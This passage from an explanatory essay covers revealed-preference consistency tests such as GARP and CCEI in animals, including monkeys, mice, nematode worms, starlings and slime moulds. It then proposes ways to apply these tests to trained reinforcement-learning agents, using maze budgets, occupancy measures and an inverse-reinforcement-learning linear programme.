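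Experience may account for some of this consistency. In an early test on an inexperienced monkey, the indifference curves depended on which end the experimenters started from. This did not recur in monkeys with several months' experience of the same range of rewards. Preferences also changed with the monkey's condition. After drinking 100 to 175 ml of grape juice, the monkeys gave up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape. Some liquids were unwelcome, and a monkey would accept more lemon juice or saline only if it also got more blackcurrant. Ordinary GARP assumes that more is better, so applying it to choices involving such liquids would give misleading results.

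*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) tested 15 mice in cages with four water dispensers. An electronic tag identified each mouse, so a dispenser could give different mice different rewards. The mice learned the rewards by visiting the dispensers during an 18-hour session. The rewards differed either in volume, from 6 to 22 microlitres, or in the probability of getting any water, from 20 to 80 per cent. The next night the experimenters swapped the positions of the two best dispensers, so that they would not mistake a mouse's preference for a corner for a preference for the reward there.

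The mice's preferences were transitive, and adding a worse option did not change how they ranked the others. But each experiment varied only one feature, so a mouse could pass just by telling more water from less, without having to trade one feature off against another. Nearly all known violations, in organisms from birds to slime moulds, involve options that differ in at least two features.

### A worm with 302 neurons

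*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports a full GARP test on an animal with only 302 neurons. The goods were two species of edible bacteria, one of which is the better food because worms grow faster on it.

A small vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle, at the border between two streams of liquid. Each stream carried one of the foods, and the worm's head was free to swing between them. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes counted the contractions, which biologists call pumps. Each pump takes in roughly the same volume of liquid, so doubling the density of bacteria halves the effort needed to swallow one:

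price of a food = 1 ÷ density

A thinner stream yielded less food per pump from the start, so the worm did not have to learn this price before the test. The experimenters did not have to enforce a budget either, because a worm could not use the same pump in both streams. Worms differed a lot in how often they pumped, so the analysis used the share of pumps in each stream. For example, if the better food has density 1 and the poorer food density 3, a worm that splits its pumps equally gets 0.5 units of the better food and 1.5 of the poorer one.

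Seven combinations of densities gave seven budget lines. The experimenters tested 203 worms, about half of which had been trained by spending the previous day on a plate with both foods. Each worm fed for 12 minutes on one budget, because a longer test might have made it full and changed its preferences. On average, the worms spent more of their pumps on the better food when it was relatively denser. When it was very sparse, they spent most of their pumps on the poorer food. Katzen and colleagues averaged the choices on each budget and found no GARP violations in either the trained or the untrained group.

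### How much the worm result shows

The seven budgets were a weak test. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a random chooser would pass with probability 0.87, so the test's power was only 0.13. Two random choosers, one for each group, would both pass about three times in four.

Each worm also faced only one budget, so no worm could make inconsistent choices. The test compared the average choices of different sets of worms. Averages of random choices look consistent, as they did with Becker's consumers. The 0.87 figure treats each average as a single random choice, so it understates how easily a population of random worms would pass.

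Relative price affected the worms' choices far too strongly for them to have been choosing at random. This is good evidence that worms respond to prices in an orderly way on average, but much weaker evidence that any individual worm has a stable ranking of bundles. Kagel and Battalio had already argued for studying animals one at a time, because group totals can violate the theory even if every individual obeys it. A test on totals therefore can neither confirm nor refute a theory of individuals.

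Katzen and colleagues checked whether sampling error could have hidden a violation of GARP. They simulated 100 million sets of averages using the standard errors in their data, and none violated it. The averages were therefore precise enough for the test, but the simulations do not show how individual worms would choose.

Katzen and colleagues also considered a harder set of 11 budgets, which Harbaugh, Krause and Berry had used with children. A random chooser passes it with probability 0.06. No worm faced these budgets. The experimenters fitted a curve to the worms' choices on the original seven budgets and used it to predict their choices on the 11. The predicted choices had no violations, and even with random error added they passed at least 98 per cent of the time. But the shape of the fitted curve guarantees this result, as Katzen and colleagues prove, so the prediction is not a second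 test.

### Steering towards food

The curve shows how the share of pumps in the better food rises with that food's relative density. Katzen and colleagues found that worms pump at nearly the same rate in both streams, so this share depends almost entirely on where the head spends its time. A worm's head constantly swings from side to side, and the worm steers by making some swings longer than others.

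One pair of sensory neurons, called AWC, probably contributes. The AWC neuron that the experimenters recorded from became more active when the food changed from better to poorer, and earlier work had shown that activating AWC cuts a head swing short. A swing into the poorer stream would therefore end sooner, leaving the head in the better stream for longer. AWC cannot be the only contributor, because its response was strongest when the two foods were equally dense, and the proposed mechanism also relies on other sensory neurons. The experimenters also found that AWC's activity did not track the utility of what the worm ate.

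Such steering is enough to satisfy GARP if the worm never gives a food a smaller share of its time when that food becomes relatively denser. The proof is short:

1. Two budget lines can cross only if one offers more of the better food to a worm that eats nothing else, and the other offers more of the poorer food. Call the first line B and the second A.
2. The better food is relatively denser on B, so the worm gives it at least as large a share of its pumps there. It therefore gets more of the better food on B than on A.
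3. For the two choices to conflict, each chosen bundle must lie inside the other budget line. The lines' positions allow this only if the worm got more of the better food on A than on B, which contradicts the second step.

With two goods, every violation includes a pair of choices that conflict with each other. The worm never makes such a pair, so it passes the test however many budgets it faces, without having to compare one bundle with another.

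The rule that reproduced GPT-3.5's answers divides points in proportion to the exchange rates. It is a special case of the curve that Katzen and colleagues fitted to the worms. A worm following this rule would divide its pumps between the foods in proportion to their densities. The same family of utility functions can describe both GPT-3.5's choices and the worms'.

It is less clear what the worms might have been maximising. A worm maximising its food intake would have stayed in the denser stream, one that wanted only the better food would have stayed in the stream that carried it, and one maximising growth would have fed from a single stream on every budget. The worms ate some of both foods throughout. They may have been unable to hold their heads still, or may have benefited from variety.

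### Doing the same with trained agents

An agent with frozen weights and no memory can't get used to a new price over time, as a rat could over a month, so the price has to be visible or physically present when the agent chooses. The monkey experiment used visible quantities, which the animals had learned to read over months of training. The worm experiment used density, which affected every mouthful. In either case, the agent should have met a similar range of prices during training. Otherwise it may break down as the hungry rats did, and the test would measure how it copes with unfamiliar prices instead of what it prefers.

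The worm experimenters could not test one animal on all seven budgets without letting it get full. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this problem by returning the same agent to the same starting state before every budget. This also prevents habits from carrying over, as they may have done with root beer. The tester then has no reason to pool agents from different training runs, which may have learned different preferences.

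The tester can easily copy the simplest animal controls by swapping the positions of the goods, as with the mice, and by multiplying the rewards and the effort by the same factor, as Allison and colleagues did with licks and presses. The agent's choices should stay the same in both cases, unless it has a real reason to prefer a particular position or delivery size. The tester should also record any income the agent leaves unspent, because the breakdown with food and water appeared there.

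The tester also needs a more demanding baseline than a random chooser. An agent that always spends a fixed share of its budget on each good will pass GARP with any number of goods, and one that steers like the worm will pass any test with two goods. Running both rules on the chosen budgets would show whether the trained agent's choices differ from theirs. Adding a third good makes the test harder for the steering agent, because the proof that it always passes holds only for two goods.

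## Why can an agent that maximises well look inconsistent?

An agent that maximises well can fail a GARP test, just as a worm can pass one by steering, without comparing any bundles. The test assumes that only the bundles on offer matter to a choice. If the agent was hungrier on one occasion than on another, or expected to get the rejected bundle later, two sensible choices can look inconsistent.

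*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because dinner changed what she wanted. An experimenter can easily miss a similar change of internal state in a bird or a trained agent.

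### Hungry starlings

Adding a third, clearly worse option, known as a decoy, often changes how people choose between two others. If the decoy makes people choose one of the original options more often, their choices violate a condition called regularity. Biologists have reported similar effects in jays and hummingbirds, and some concluded that these animals judge each option by comparing it with the others available.

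Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected a simpler cause. Birds learn about the options by eating, so those trained with different decoys may have eaten different amounts before the test.

The starlings chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short one. Both gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. One decoy offered the large meal after twice the long wait, and the other offered a meal half the size of the small one after the same short wait. Trials were 60 seconds apart, so the size of a meal affected a bird's total intake much more than the wait did. Birds that trained with the large-meal decoy were therefore better fed.

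The experiment had three versions. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as big as the one observed if the birds' preferences had not changed.

| Decoys | Food intake | Did the less well-fed birds favour the large meal more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Extra food imitated the effect of each decoy | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Used in training | Free to differ | Apparently (p = 0.06) |
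| Used in training | Equalised with extra food | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

Feeding alone reproduced the decoys' effect, and equalising intake removed it. A further comparison supports the same explanation. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared menus of two and three after the same training, the extra option made no significant difference. When the training also differed and intake was not equalised, the small meal was significantly more popular on a menu of three (after training with the large decoy) than on a menu of two (after training with the small decoy), which looks like a violation of regularity.

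A well-fed bird loses less by choosing the worse meal because extra food benefits it less, which may be why well-fed birds showed a weaker preference. They also took longer to start each trial, so they may instead have paid less attention.

The same explanation could cover an earlier experiment on grey jays. To get a larger reward, the jays had to reach deep into a tube, which probably seems risky to them. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins in the first stage were more willing to do this than jays that had collected about 62. The original experimenters inferred a cognitive bias, but the jays with fewer raisins may just have felt shorter of food. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every such result, and they could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves because each decoy group had only six starlings.

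An animal's state can also affect how consistent its choices are. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods, and one monkey, Ada, produced several cycles when she was full. If a full monkey hardly cares which food it gets, small lapses are enough to make its choices inconsistent, so a tester could get different consistency scores from the same animal depending on how hungry it is.

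Training can affect later choices even when hunger is the same. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013), two symbols each led to the same food after 10 seconds. The birds learned one symbol in sessions where the alternative took 5 seconds, and the other in sessions where the alternative took 20. The experimenters adjusted the gaps between trials so that both kinds of session were equally rich in food. When offered both symbols together, the birds chose the one learned alongside the slower alternative 70 per cent of the time, although their pecking showed that they expected the same delay from each.

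This preference can be consistent, since a bird can rank one symbol above the other every time. It becomes a problem if the tester records both symbols as "food in 10 seconds" and treats them as one good. Freezing a trained agent's weights would preserve such a preference, so the tester should define the goods by what the agent sees as well as by what they deliver.

### When the rejected option is still there

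Revealed preference theory treats a choice as final. Outside the laboratory, an animal that turns down a food can often come back to it, and this alone can make the best strategy intransitive.

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal can look inconsistent even when it makes the best choices for staying alive over a series of decisions. If both foods in a pair will be available again, the animal can choose one now and switch to the other after a run of bad luck. The value of a risky food therefore depends on which food the animal could fall back on, so there may be no single ranking of foods that describes the best choice from every pair.

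The insurance is valuable only because the animal must stay above a threshold. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* reports simulations of people who must earn a minimum number of points to survive. As the environment got poorer and the minimum rose, the best policy for survival shifted towards gambling. The best policy for maximising average points always ignored risk. A change in attitude to risk is therefore harder to justify for an agent trained on a simple sum of rewards than for one that has to keep a fuel tank from running dry.

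*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) finds intransitive choices without any such threshold. The modelled animal maximises its long-run rate of food gain. The foods it sees now help predict which will be available soon, and some foods take longer to eat than others. In the model, foods appear and disappear at random, but an invented example with fixed times is easier to follow.

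Suppose an animal gains an average of 1 unit of energy a minute from ordinary foraging. Occasionally it finds two of the following three foods together, and each disappears unless the animal starts eating it in time.

| | Energy | Minutes to eat | Disappears after | Gain over ordinary foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food A | 7 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Food B | 6 | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 6 − 4 = 2 |
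| Food C | 3 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 3 − 2 = 1 |

When the animal meets A and B, whichever it leaves will be gone by the time it has finished eating, so it should take A and gain 3 instead of 2. The same is true of B and C, so it should take B and gain 2 instead of 1. When it meets A and C, it loses C if it starts with A, and gains only 3. But C takes only 2 minutes to eat and A lasts for 3, so if the animal starts with C, it can eat both and gain 4.

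The best choices are A over B, B over C, and C over A. An observer who recorded only the first food eaten from each pair would conclude that the animal's preferences are cyclic, even though it made the best choice every time.

A third option can change which of two others is the better choice. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase if only A and B are for sale, but A may be better if C is also for sale, because renovation times differ. For instance, if A is quick to renovate, the developer may finish it in time to buy C.

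In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggests that some laboratory animals look irrational because they evolved to decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, but experimenters offer them two at once. Trained agents can face the same mismatch. Brown and Young's agents trained with one object in each maze and first encountered two together in the preference test.

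### Context effects that hunger and timing do not explain

Odour experiments on *C. elegans* provide better evidence of real inconsistency. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) let 200 to 400 worms at a time crawl around a plate with spots of two attractive odours and counted how many went to each. They then repeated the test with a third odour on the plate. In most combinations, the third odour had no significant effect on the worms' preference between the other two.

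The exceptions depended on which neurons detect which odours. Both neurons in a pair called AWC detect benzaldehyde, but only one of them detects butanone. A different pair, AWA, detects pyrazine. When the worms chose between benzaldehyde and pyrazine, adding butanone, which shares a neuron with benzaldehyde but not with pyrazine, made benzaldehyde less popular relative to pyrazine. Some combinations of this kind reversed the worms' preference.

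Worms found a spot with both butanone and benzaldehyde more attractive than one with benzaldehyde alone. This is evidence against an explanation Cohen and colleagues considered, that avoiding this mixture might be sensible, for example because it indicates something harmful in the wild. Mutants in which both AWC neurons detect butanone reversed their preferences at lower concentrations of the third odour, as expected if the odours interfere with each other inside a neuron.

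The proposed mechanism is normalisation, in which a neuron's response to one input is scaled down as its total input rises. This stops strong smells from saturating the neuron, but it makes the response to one odour depend on the others. A simple version is

response to an odour = its strength ÷ (1 + total strength of all odours reaching that neuron)

Suppose odour A has strength 9 and reaches one neuron, while odour B has strength 4 and reaches another.

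| | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 9/10 = 0.9 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| A third odour of strength 5 reaches both neurons | 9/15 = 0.6 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| The third odour reaches only A's neuron | 9/15 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The worm prefers A in the first two cases and B in the third. The numbers are invented and the wiring is simpler than a real worm's, but the example shows why an odour that reaches both neurons can leave the ranking intact, while one that affects them unequally can reverse it.

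Worms can also show cyclic preferences when offered only two odours at a time. According to *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The majority choices of a group can form such a cycle even if each individual is consistent, because individuals may rank the options differently, but the experimenters ruled that out. Katzen and colleagues found no violations of consistency in the same species when the goods were two foods at varying densities, so consistent choices between one pair of goods are weak evidence that the animal's other choices are consistent.

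The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no neurons, feeds by growing tubes towards food. Its preference between two foods can change when other foods are available. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to how the tubes grow. A tube that carries more fluid gets thicker and then carries even more, so a small early lead can grow until the mould commits to one food.

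Their mathematical model has two regimes. With weak flow, it settles into a single state in which the best option has a small lead, such as 36 per cent against 32 per cent for each of two others. With strong flow, there are several stable states, and the mould may commit to a worse option that gets ahead early. The mould decides best near the boundary between the regimes, which moves to stronger flow as the number of options rises. A flow that suits two options is therefore badly tuned for four, and vice versa. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* recruit each other to new nests through much weaker feedback, and in some experiments their preferences stay the same when options are added.

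These effects are real inconsistencies, but the mechanism that produces them may still be a good one. Nicolis and colleagues regard positive feedback as a shortcut that often gives fast and accurate decisions. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues make a stronger claim about people, who seem to discard information about whichever option looks worse at a given moment. This makes their choices intransitive, but it can improve accuracy when the brain's own signals are noisy. A low consistency score is therefore weak evidence that an agent earns less reward than it could.

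### Controls for a trained agent

A recurrent network's memory is a set of numbers that it updates at every step and uses at the next. Resetting the memory between budgets means restoring these numbers to their usual starting values. If the agent needs a few moves to adapt to its environment, the tester can play the same opening moves every time and save a copy of the memory after them. To check whether these steps are necessary, the tester can present the same budget after several different histories and see whether the agent's choice changes.

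Fuel, health and objects already collected can affect a trained agent's choices as hunger would, and starting every budget from the same saved state equalises them too.

The best choice can depend on how much time is left in the episode. Suppose five moves remain and the better of two objects is eight moves away. An agent that can see a clock, or count moves in its memory, should take the worse object. Starting every budget with the same number of moves left removes this reason for choosing differently. An agent with neither a clock nor a memory can't respond to the deadline, but the deadline still limits what it can reach. The tester has to leave unreachable bundles out of the budget set, or they will count as rejected in the comparison matrix.

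Discounting makes an agent's preferences depend on how far away the rewards are. With γ = 0.9 and no penalty for each move, a reward of 3 that takes ten moves to reach has a discounted value of 3 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.16. A reward of 2 that takes two moves has a value of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The agent should take the smaller reward here and the larger one when both are equally far away. These choices look inconsistent if the tester ignores distance. The tester can avoid this by placing the rewards at equal distances or by counting the delay as part of each option.

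But discounting doesn't explain why an agent would switch from one reward to the other when both move further away by the same amount. Adding ten moves to both routes, for example, multiplies both values by 0.9¹⁰, so their order stays the same.

Ending the episode after a single choice stops the agent from going back for what it left behind. But a frozen agent's policy doesn't change when the tester changes the rule. If its training episodes let it collect several objects, it may still take the quick one first, like the animal that started with food C. The rule therefore has to apply during training too, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes, where reaching the object ended the episode. For an agent trained under other rules, the tester can treat everything it collects in the episode as one bundle and ignore the order.

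The hardest case is when an agent's choice between two objects changes because a third is on the screen, since this may or may not be a fault. The third object might have been a useful clue in training, for example if a key usually meant that a nearby door would open, or it might just disturb the network's response to the other two. Some neural networks contain layers that rescale each signal according to the strength of the others, which could have much the same effect as normalisation in the worm.

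Keeping the rest of the screen identical for every budget removes the effect in either case, but it also hides a genuine weakness. The tester should run each budget twice, once on a plain screen and once with an extra object that meant nothing in training and that the agent can see but never reach. If choices are consistent on the plain screen but change when the object appears, the agent has a context effect like the worm's, and the tester should report it.

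### The price of redefining the options

Each of these explanations changes the description of what the agent chose. The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that choices like those in McNamara and colleagues' model only seem intransitive because there are really more than three options. In the example with three foods, the animal that started with C was choosing "C, then A". Counting that as a separate option gives the ranking

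C then A (4) > A (3) > B (2) > C alone (1)

and the cycle disappears.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues mention a guest who takes a mango from a basket with many mangoes and one apple, but takes an apple when the basket has equal numbers of both. Taking the last apple would be rude, so "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options, and the guest's choices are consistent.

But a tester can always add another detail to the description of an option. A red ring can become a red ring on the left, on the third move, with a black cross in view and half a tank of fuel. If the description includes everything about the occasion, no option ever appears on two menus. Every agent then passes, as with Dean and Martin's choice sets that share no options, so the test has zero power.

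The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* makes a similar point about preferences over complete histories of the world. Hardly any such preferences are irrational, and the money-pump argument fails because nobody trades one complete history for another. A consistency test on histories would be uninformative, just as finding a reward function that a policy maximises is uninformative because one exists for every policy.

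The starling experiment suggests a way to limit redefinition. Explaining the decoy effect by hunger led to two predictions that could have failed: extra food alone should shift the birds' preference, and equal feeding should remove the decoy effect. A tester who blames an agent's violations on low fuel should run new budgets with the fuel level fixed and check whether the violations disappear. Random choosers should still fail on those budgets. If the agent's violations remain, the tester has to count them as inconsistency or find another explanation that gives a testable prediction.

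## How can a reinforcement learning environment be made into a budget experiment?

A maze has no prices or income, so the experimenter has to add them. The design below is a proposal that combines existing parts, and no one has reported running it as an experiment. It takes the limited income from the rats' lever presses, the visible prices from the monkeys' bars of juice, the crossing budgets from laboratory tests on people, and the maze from Brown and Young.

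### Steps as income

The agent starts each episode on a central square. A corridor on the left leads to a red cross, and a corridor on the right leads to a blue ring. When the agent reaches an object, it collects the object and immediately returns to the central square, and a new object of the same kind appears. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

The step limit is the agent's income, and the price of an object is the number of steps it takes to reach. With 8 steps, a cross two squares away and a ring one square away, the agent can collect any bundle for which

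2 × crosses + rings ≤ 8

The agent receives an image of the whole maze, so it can see both prices before it moves. The image should also show the steps remaining and how many objects of each kind the agent has collected. Without these counts, an agent with no memory would see the same picture every time it returned to the centre, and could not decide to stop after collecting one cross.

If distance is the price, an agent that always heads for the nearest object would always buy the cheaper one, and would look as if it were maximising the total number of objects. The tester can check for this by putting both objects next to the centre and making each take several steps to unlock, with a bar showing how many. The budgets stay the same, so an agent with stable preferences should choose the same bundles in both versions.

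The reward has to make both kinds of object worth collecting. In the example below, the return is the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, so the first cross adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, and rings add the same amounts. The example ignores discounting, but γ = 0.99 would give the same best bundles.

### Running the experiment

1. Train the agent on mazes with random corridor lengths, say from 2 to 10 squares, and random step limits. Hold back some combinations of lengths for the test.
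2. Freeze the weights. Start every test episode from the same state, apart from the prices and the step limit.
3. Draw random budgets that cross. If the step limit never changes and the two lengths are independent, about half of all pairs of budgets will have one budget inside the other. To avoid this, set each limit so that a reference bundle, such as ten crosses and ten rings, would use up roughly all the steps.
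4. Test the agent on the combinations held back from training, then separately on longer corridors than it has ever seen.
5. Compute the CCEI for each agent and each set of budgets, and do the same for simulated random choosers.

The third step borrows the compensated price change from the rat experiments.

If the CCEI falls only on the longer corridors, the agent's preferences may have changed, or the agent may just be bad at walking down them. The tester can find out which by placing a single object at the end of a long corridor and checking whether the agent collects it without wasting steps.

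Because an agent can't collect part of an object, it may end with a few steps left but too few to collect another. The matrix should therefore count a bundle as strictly within budget only if collecting it would have left enough steps for one more object. An agent that leaves that many steps unused, or uses steps bumping into walls, has wasted part of its budget, and the tester should report the wasted share next to the CCEI. Counting idle steps as a third good, like the pigeons' leisure, would account for every step, but it would also give an agent that never moved a CCEI of 1.

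The random choosers provide a benchmark for a poor score on these budgets. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, Chen and colleagues subtracted a random chooser's score from each CCEI, and the differences averaged about 0.28. Random choosers therefore scored about 0.72 on the 25 budgets, so an agent that scored 0.75 would barely have beaten them.

Researchers usually train several copies of an agent from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of experience, and then average the results. Averaging is a mistake here because each copy makes its own choices. Suppose each copy has 8 steps to spend, and one always buys the more expensive object. It takes (4, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 4) at prices (1, 2), which gives a CCEI of 0.5, the lowest possible at these prices. Another copy always buys the cheaper object, so it takes (0, 8) and (8, 0). The averages of the two copies' bundles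 are (2, 4) and (4, 2), which have a CCEI of 1.

### Three agents on two budgets

The smallest useful example has 8 steps and two mazes, one with prices (2, 1) and the other with prices (1, 2). The first quantity in each bundle is the number of crosses.

| Agent | Bundle at (2, 1) | Bundle at (1, 2) | Share of best return | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | (1, 6) | (6, 1) | 100% | 1 |
| Inconsistent | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | 91% | 0.875 |
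| Crosses only | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | 70% | 1 |

The optimal agent earns √1 + √6, or about 3.45, in each maze. Each of its bundles would have taken 13 steps in the other maze, so the two choices cannot conflict. The inconsistent agent chooses the bundles from the earlier two-good failure and earns √3 + √2, or about 3.15. Those bundles violate GARP even when goods come only in whole units.

The agent that collects only crosses earns 2 in one maze and 2.83 in the other. In the second maze it collected (8, 0) when it could have collected (4, 0), and it could not have collected (8, 0) in the first. Its choices are consistent with a preference for crosses alone.

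Ranking the agents by return would put the inconsistent agent well above the one that wants only crosses, and ranking them by CCEI would reverse the order. An agent that picked at random among the five bundles that use exactly 8 steps in each maze would earn 86 per cent of the best return on average. It would also pass GARP 84 per cent of the time, because only two of the five bundles in each maze are within budget in the other. Two budgets are enough to explain the scores, but testing an agent would take many more.

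### Why a fixed reward per object gives all-or-nothing choices

Engineers more often pay a fixed reward for each object, whatever the agent has already collected. If a cross is worth w₁ and a ring w₂, the return is

w₁ × crosses + w₂ × rings

A step spent on crosses then earns w₁/p₁, where p₁ is the price of a cross, and a step spent on rings earns w₂/p₂. These rates don't change as the agent collects more, so the best plan is to spend every step on the object with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, every mixture is equally good.

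Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, simulated a radar whose utility was the sum of two quantities. The radar put its whole budget into whichever quantity used less of the budget per unit.

All-or-nothing choices can still pass or fail GARP, but each one reveals little. If the agent chooses only crosses, the tester learns only that w₁/w₂ is at least p₁/p₂, and needs many price ratios to find where the agent switches. Giving a smaller reward for each further object of the same kind avoids this problem, because the quantities the agent chooses then show how it trades one object off against the other.

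### Occupancy measures as bundles

Most environments don't have two goods at the ends of two corridors. The same idea still works if every combination of a state and an action counts as a good. The quantity of that good is the number of times the agent is expected to be in state s and take action a, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = the sum, over times t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γᵗ × the probability of being in s and taking a at time t

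The full list of these quantities is the policy's occupancy measure, which serves as its bundle. For example, an agent that stays on one square for ever with γ = 0.9 has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, for that square and the action of staying. If each such step earns 0.2, its return is 2. In general,

expected return = the sum, over all s and a, of r(s, a) × d(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as splitting the return into two steps. Getting from the policy to its occupancy measure doesn't involve the reward at all, and getting from the occupancy measure to the return is linear. Any reward function of this kind therefore amounts to a fixed value per visit, like the fixed reward per object.

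The environment determines the budget set. An agent can't visit a square more often than it arrives there, so for every state s,

the sum over actions a of d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ × the sum, over all s′ and a′, of P(s | s′, a′) × d(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) calls these equations the Bellman flow constraints. Any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Moving a wall changes P, which changes the available bundles, just as a price change does in a shop.

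Unlike shopping baskets, occupancy measures all have the same total quantity, 1/(1 − γ), so no policy can have more of everything than another. The rule that more is better, which ordinary GARP needs to establish strict preferences, is therefore of no use here.

### One reward for several environments

The tester can ask more specifically whether a single reward function makes the agent's policy the best available in every environment. Standard software can answer this quickly with a linear programme, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

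Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the conditions for one environment. To extend them, number the environments k = 1, 2, … and let dₖ be the agent's occupancy measure in environment k. The unknowns are one reward r(s, a), shared by all the environments, and a separate number vₖ(s) for each state in each environment. They must satisfy

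(1) vₖ(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of Pₖ(s′ | s, a) × vₖ(s′), for every k, s and a

(2) the sum over s of μₖ(s) × vₖ(s) = the sum over s and a of r(s, a) × dₖ(s, a), for every k

Condition (1) makes vₖ(s) a ceiling on the return that any policy can earn from state s. To see this for a whole episode, take any policy, multiply each inequality by that policy's occupancy for s and a, and add them all up. The flow constraints cancel almost everything on the left and leave

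the sum over s of μₖ(s) × vₖ(s) ≥ that policy's return

Condition (2) requires the agent's return to reach the ceiling, so no policy can do better. Conversely, if the agent's policy is the best available under r, setting vₖ(s) to the best possible return from each state s satisfies both conditions.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because every policy is then equally good. So does a constant reward in a task that never ends, which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a degenerate solution. One more condition excludes both. If uₖ is the occupancy measure of a policy that picks actions at random, the reward must satisfy

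(3) the sum, over all k, s and a, of r(s, a) × [dₖ(s, a) − uₖ(s, a)] = 1

The agent must therefore beat random play in at least one environment. An agent that acts at random fails this condition because its dₖ equals uₖ. Any positive number would work in place of 1, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best.

A maze on an 8 by 8 grid has at most 64 positions and four moves. If the reward depends only on position and move, and reaching the object ends the episode, 25 such mazes need 256 reward values, 1,600 ceilings and 6,400 inequalities of type (1), which is a small problem for modern software.

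Few trained agents are exactly optimal for any reward, so Kim and colleagues let the return fall short of the ceiling by a stated amount. The tester can instead compute the smallest shortfall, over all rewards, that makes the conditions solvable. Like the CCEI, this measures the degree of consistency instead of giving a pass or fail. Allowing a shortfall also covers errors in estimating dₖ from a limited number of episodes, which *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) handles by relaxing the constraints.

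### What the reward may depend on

In a single environment, any agent that always takes the same action in the same state passes this test, because its policy is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for every action it takes and 0 for every other action. Testing in several environments does not always rule out such agents. An agent that has memorised "right, right, down" and repeats it regardless of where the objects are also passes, because it could be rewarded for moving right on the first two squares and down on the third.

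The opposite problem arises when the state includes everything on the screen. Corridor lengths are visible, so a state from one maze never appears in another, and the programme can assign an unrelated reward to each maze.

The tester can avoid both problems by allowing rewards only for named outcomes, such as collecting a cross or a ring, regardless of where or how the agent does so. The only unknowns are then the weights w₁ and w₂, and the bundle reduces to the discounted number of objects of each kind that the agent collects. This assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on the named outcomes.

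### Why this test is stricter than GARP

If positive weights w₁ and w₂ make the agent's bundle the best available on every budget, the agent must also pass GARP, because w₁ × crosses + w₂ × rings is a utility function that increases with both quantities and rationalises the choices. An agent can also pass GARP when no such weights exist, as the optimal agent in the example does.

At prices (2, 1) that agent took (1, 6), although it could have had (0, 8) or (4, 0). For (1, 6) to be the best of the three, the weights must satisfy

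w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 8w₂ and w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 4w₁

The first inequality gives w₁ ≥ 2w₂ and the second gives w₁ ≤ 2w₂, so a cross must be worth exactly two rings. At prices (1, 2), the same reasoning shows that a ring must be worth exactly two crosses. Only w₁ = w₂ = 0 satisfies both requirements, and condition (3) excludes it.

The agent with the highest return, whose CCEI is 1, therefore fails the stricter test. The agent that collects only crosses passes, because its choices fit fixed values such as 1 for a cross and 0.1 for a ring. The highest-return agent would also pass if the tester treated the first cross, the second cross and so on as separate goods with their own weights, as its reward does, but each extra distinction makes the test easier to pass.

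The linear test has an advantage over GARP because it rejects a random chooser that GARP accepts. An occupancy measure is an average over everything the policy might do, and a random chooser's average bundles, (2, 4) and (4, 2), pass GARP. Under a linear reward, however, an average can be the best available only if every bundle in it is equally good. At prices (2, 1), four crosses would have to be worth the same as eight rings, and at prices (1, 2), eight crosses would have to be worth the same as four rings. No non-zero weights satisfy both conditions, so the random chooser fails the linear test. A less restrictive test of random outcomes could use the version of Afriat's theorem by Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), which covers choices among lotteries.

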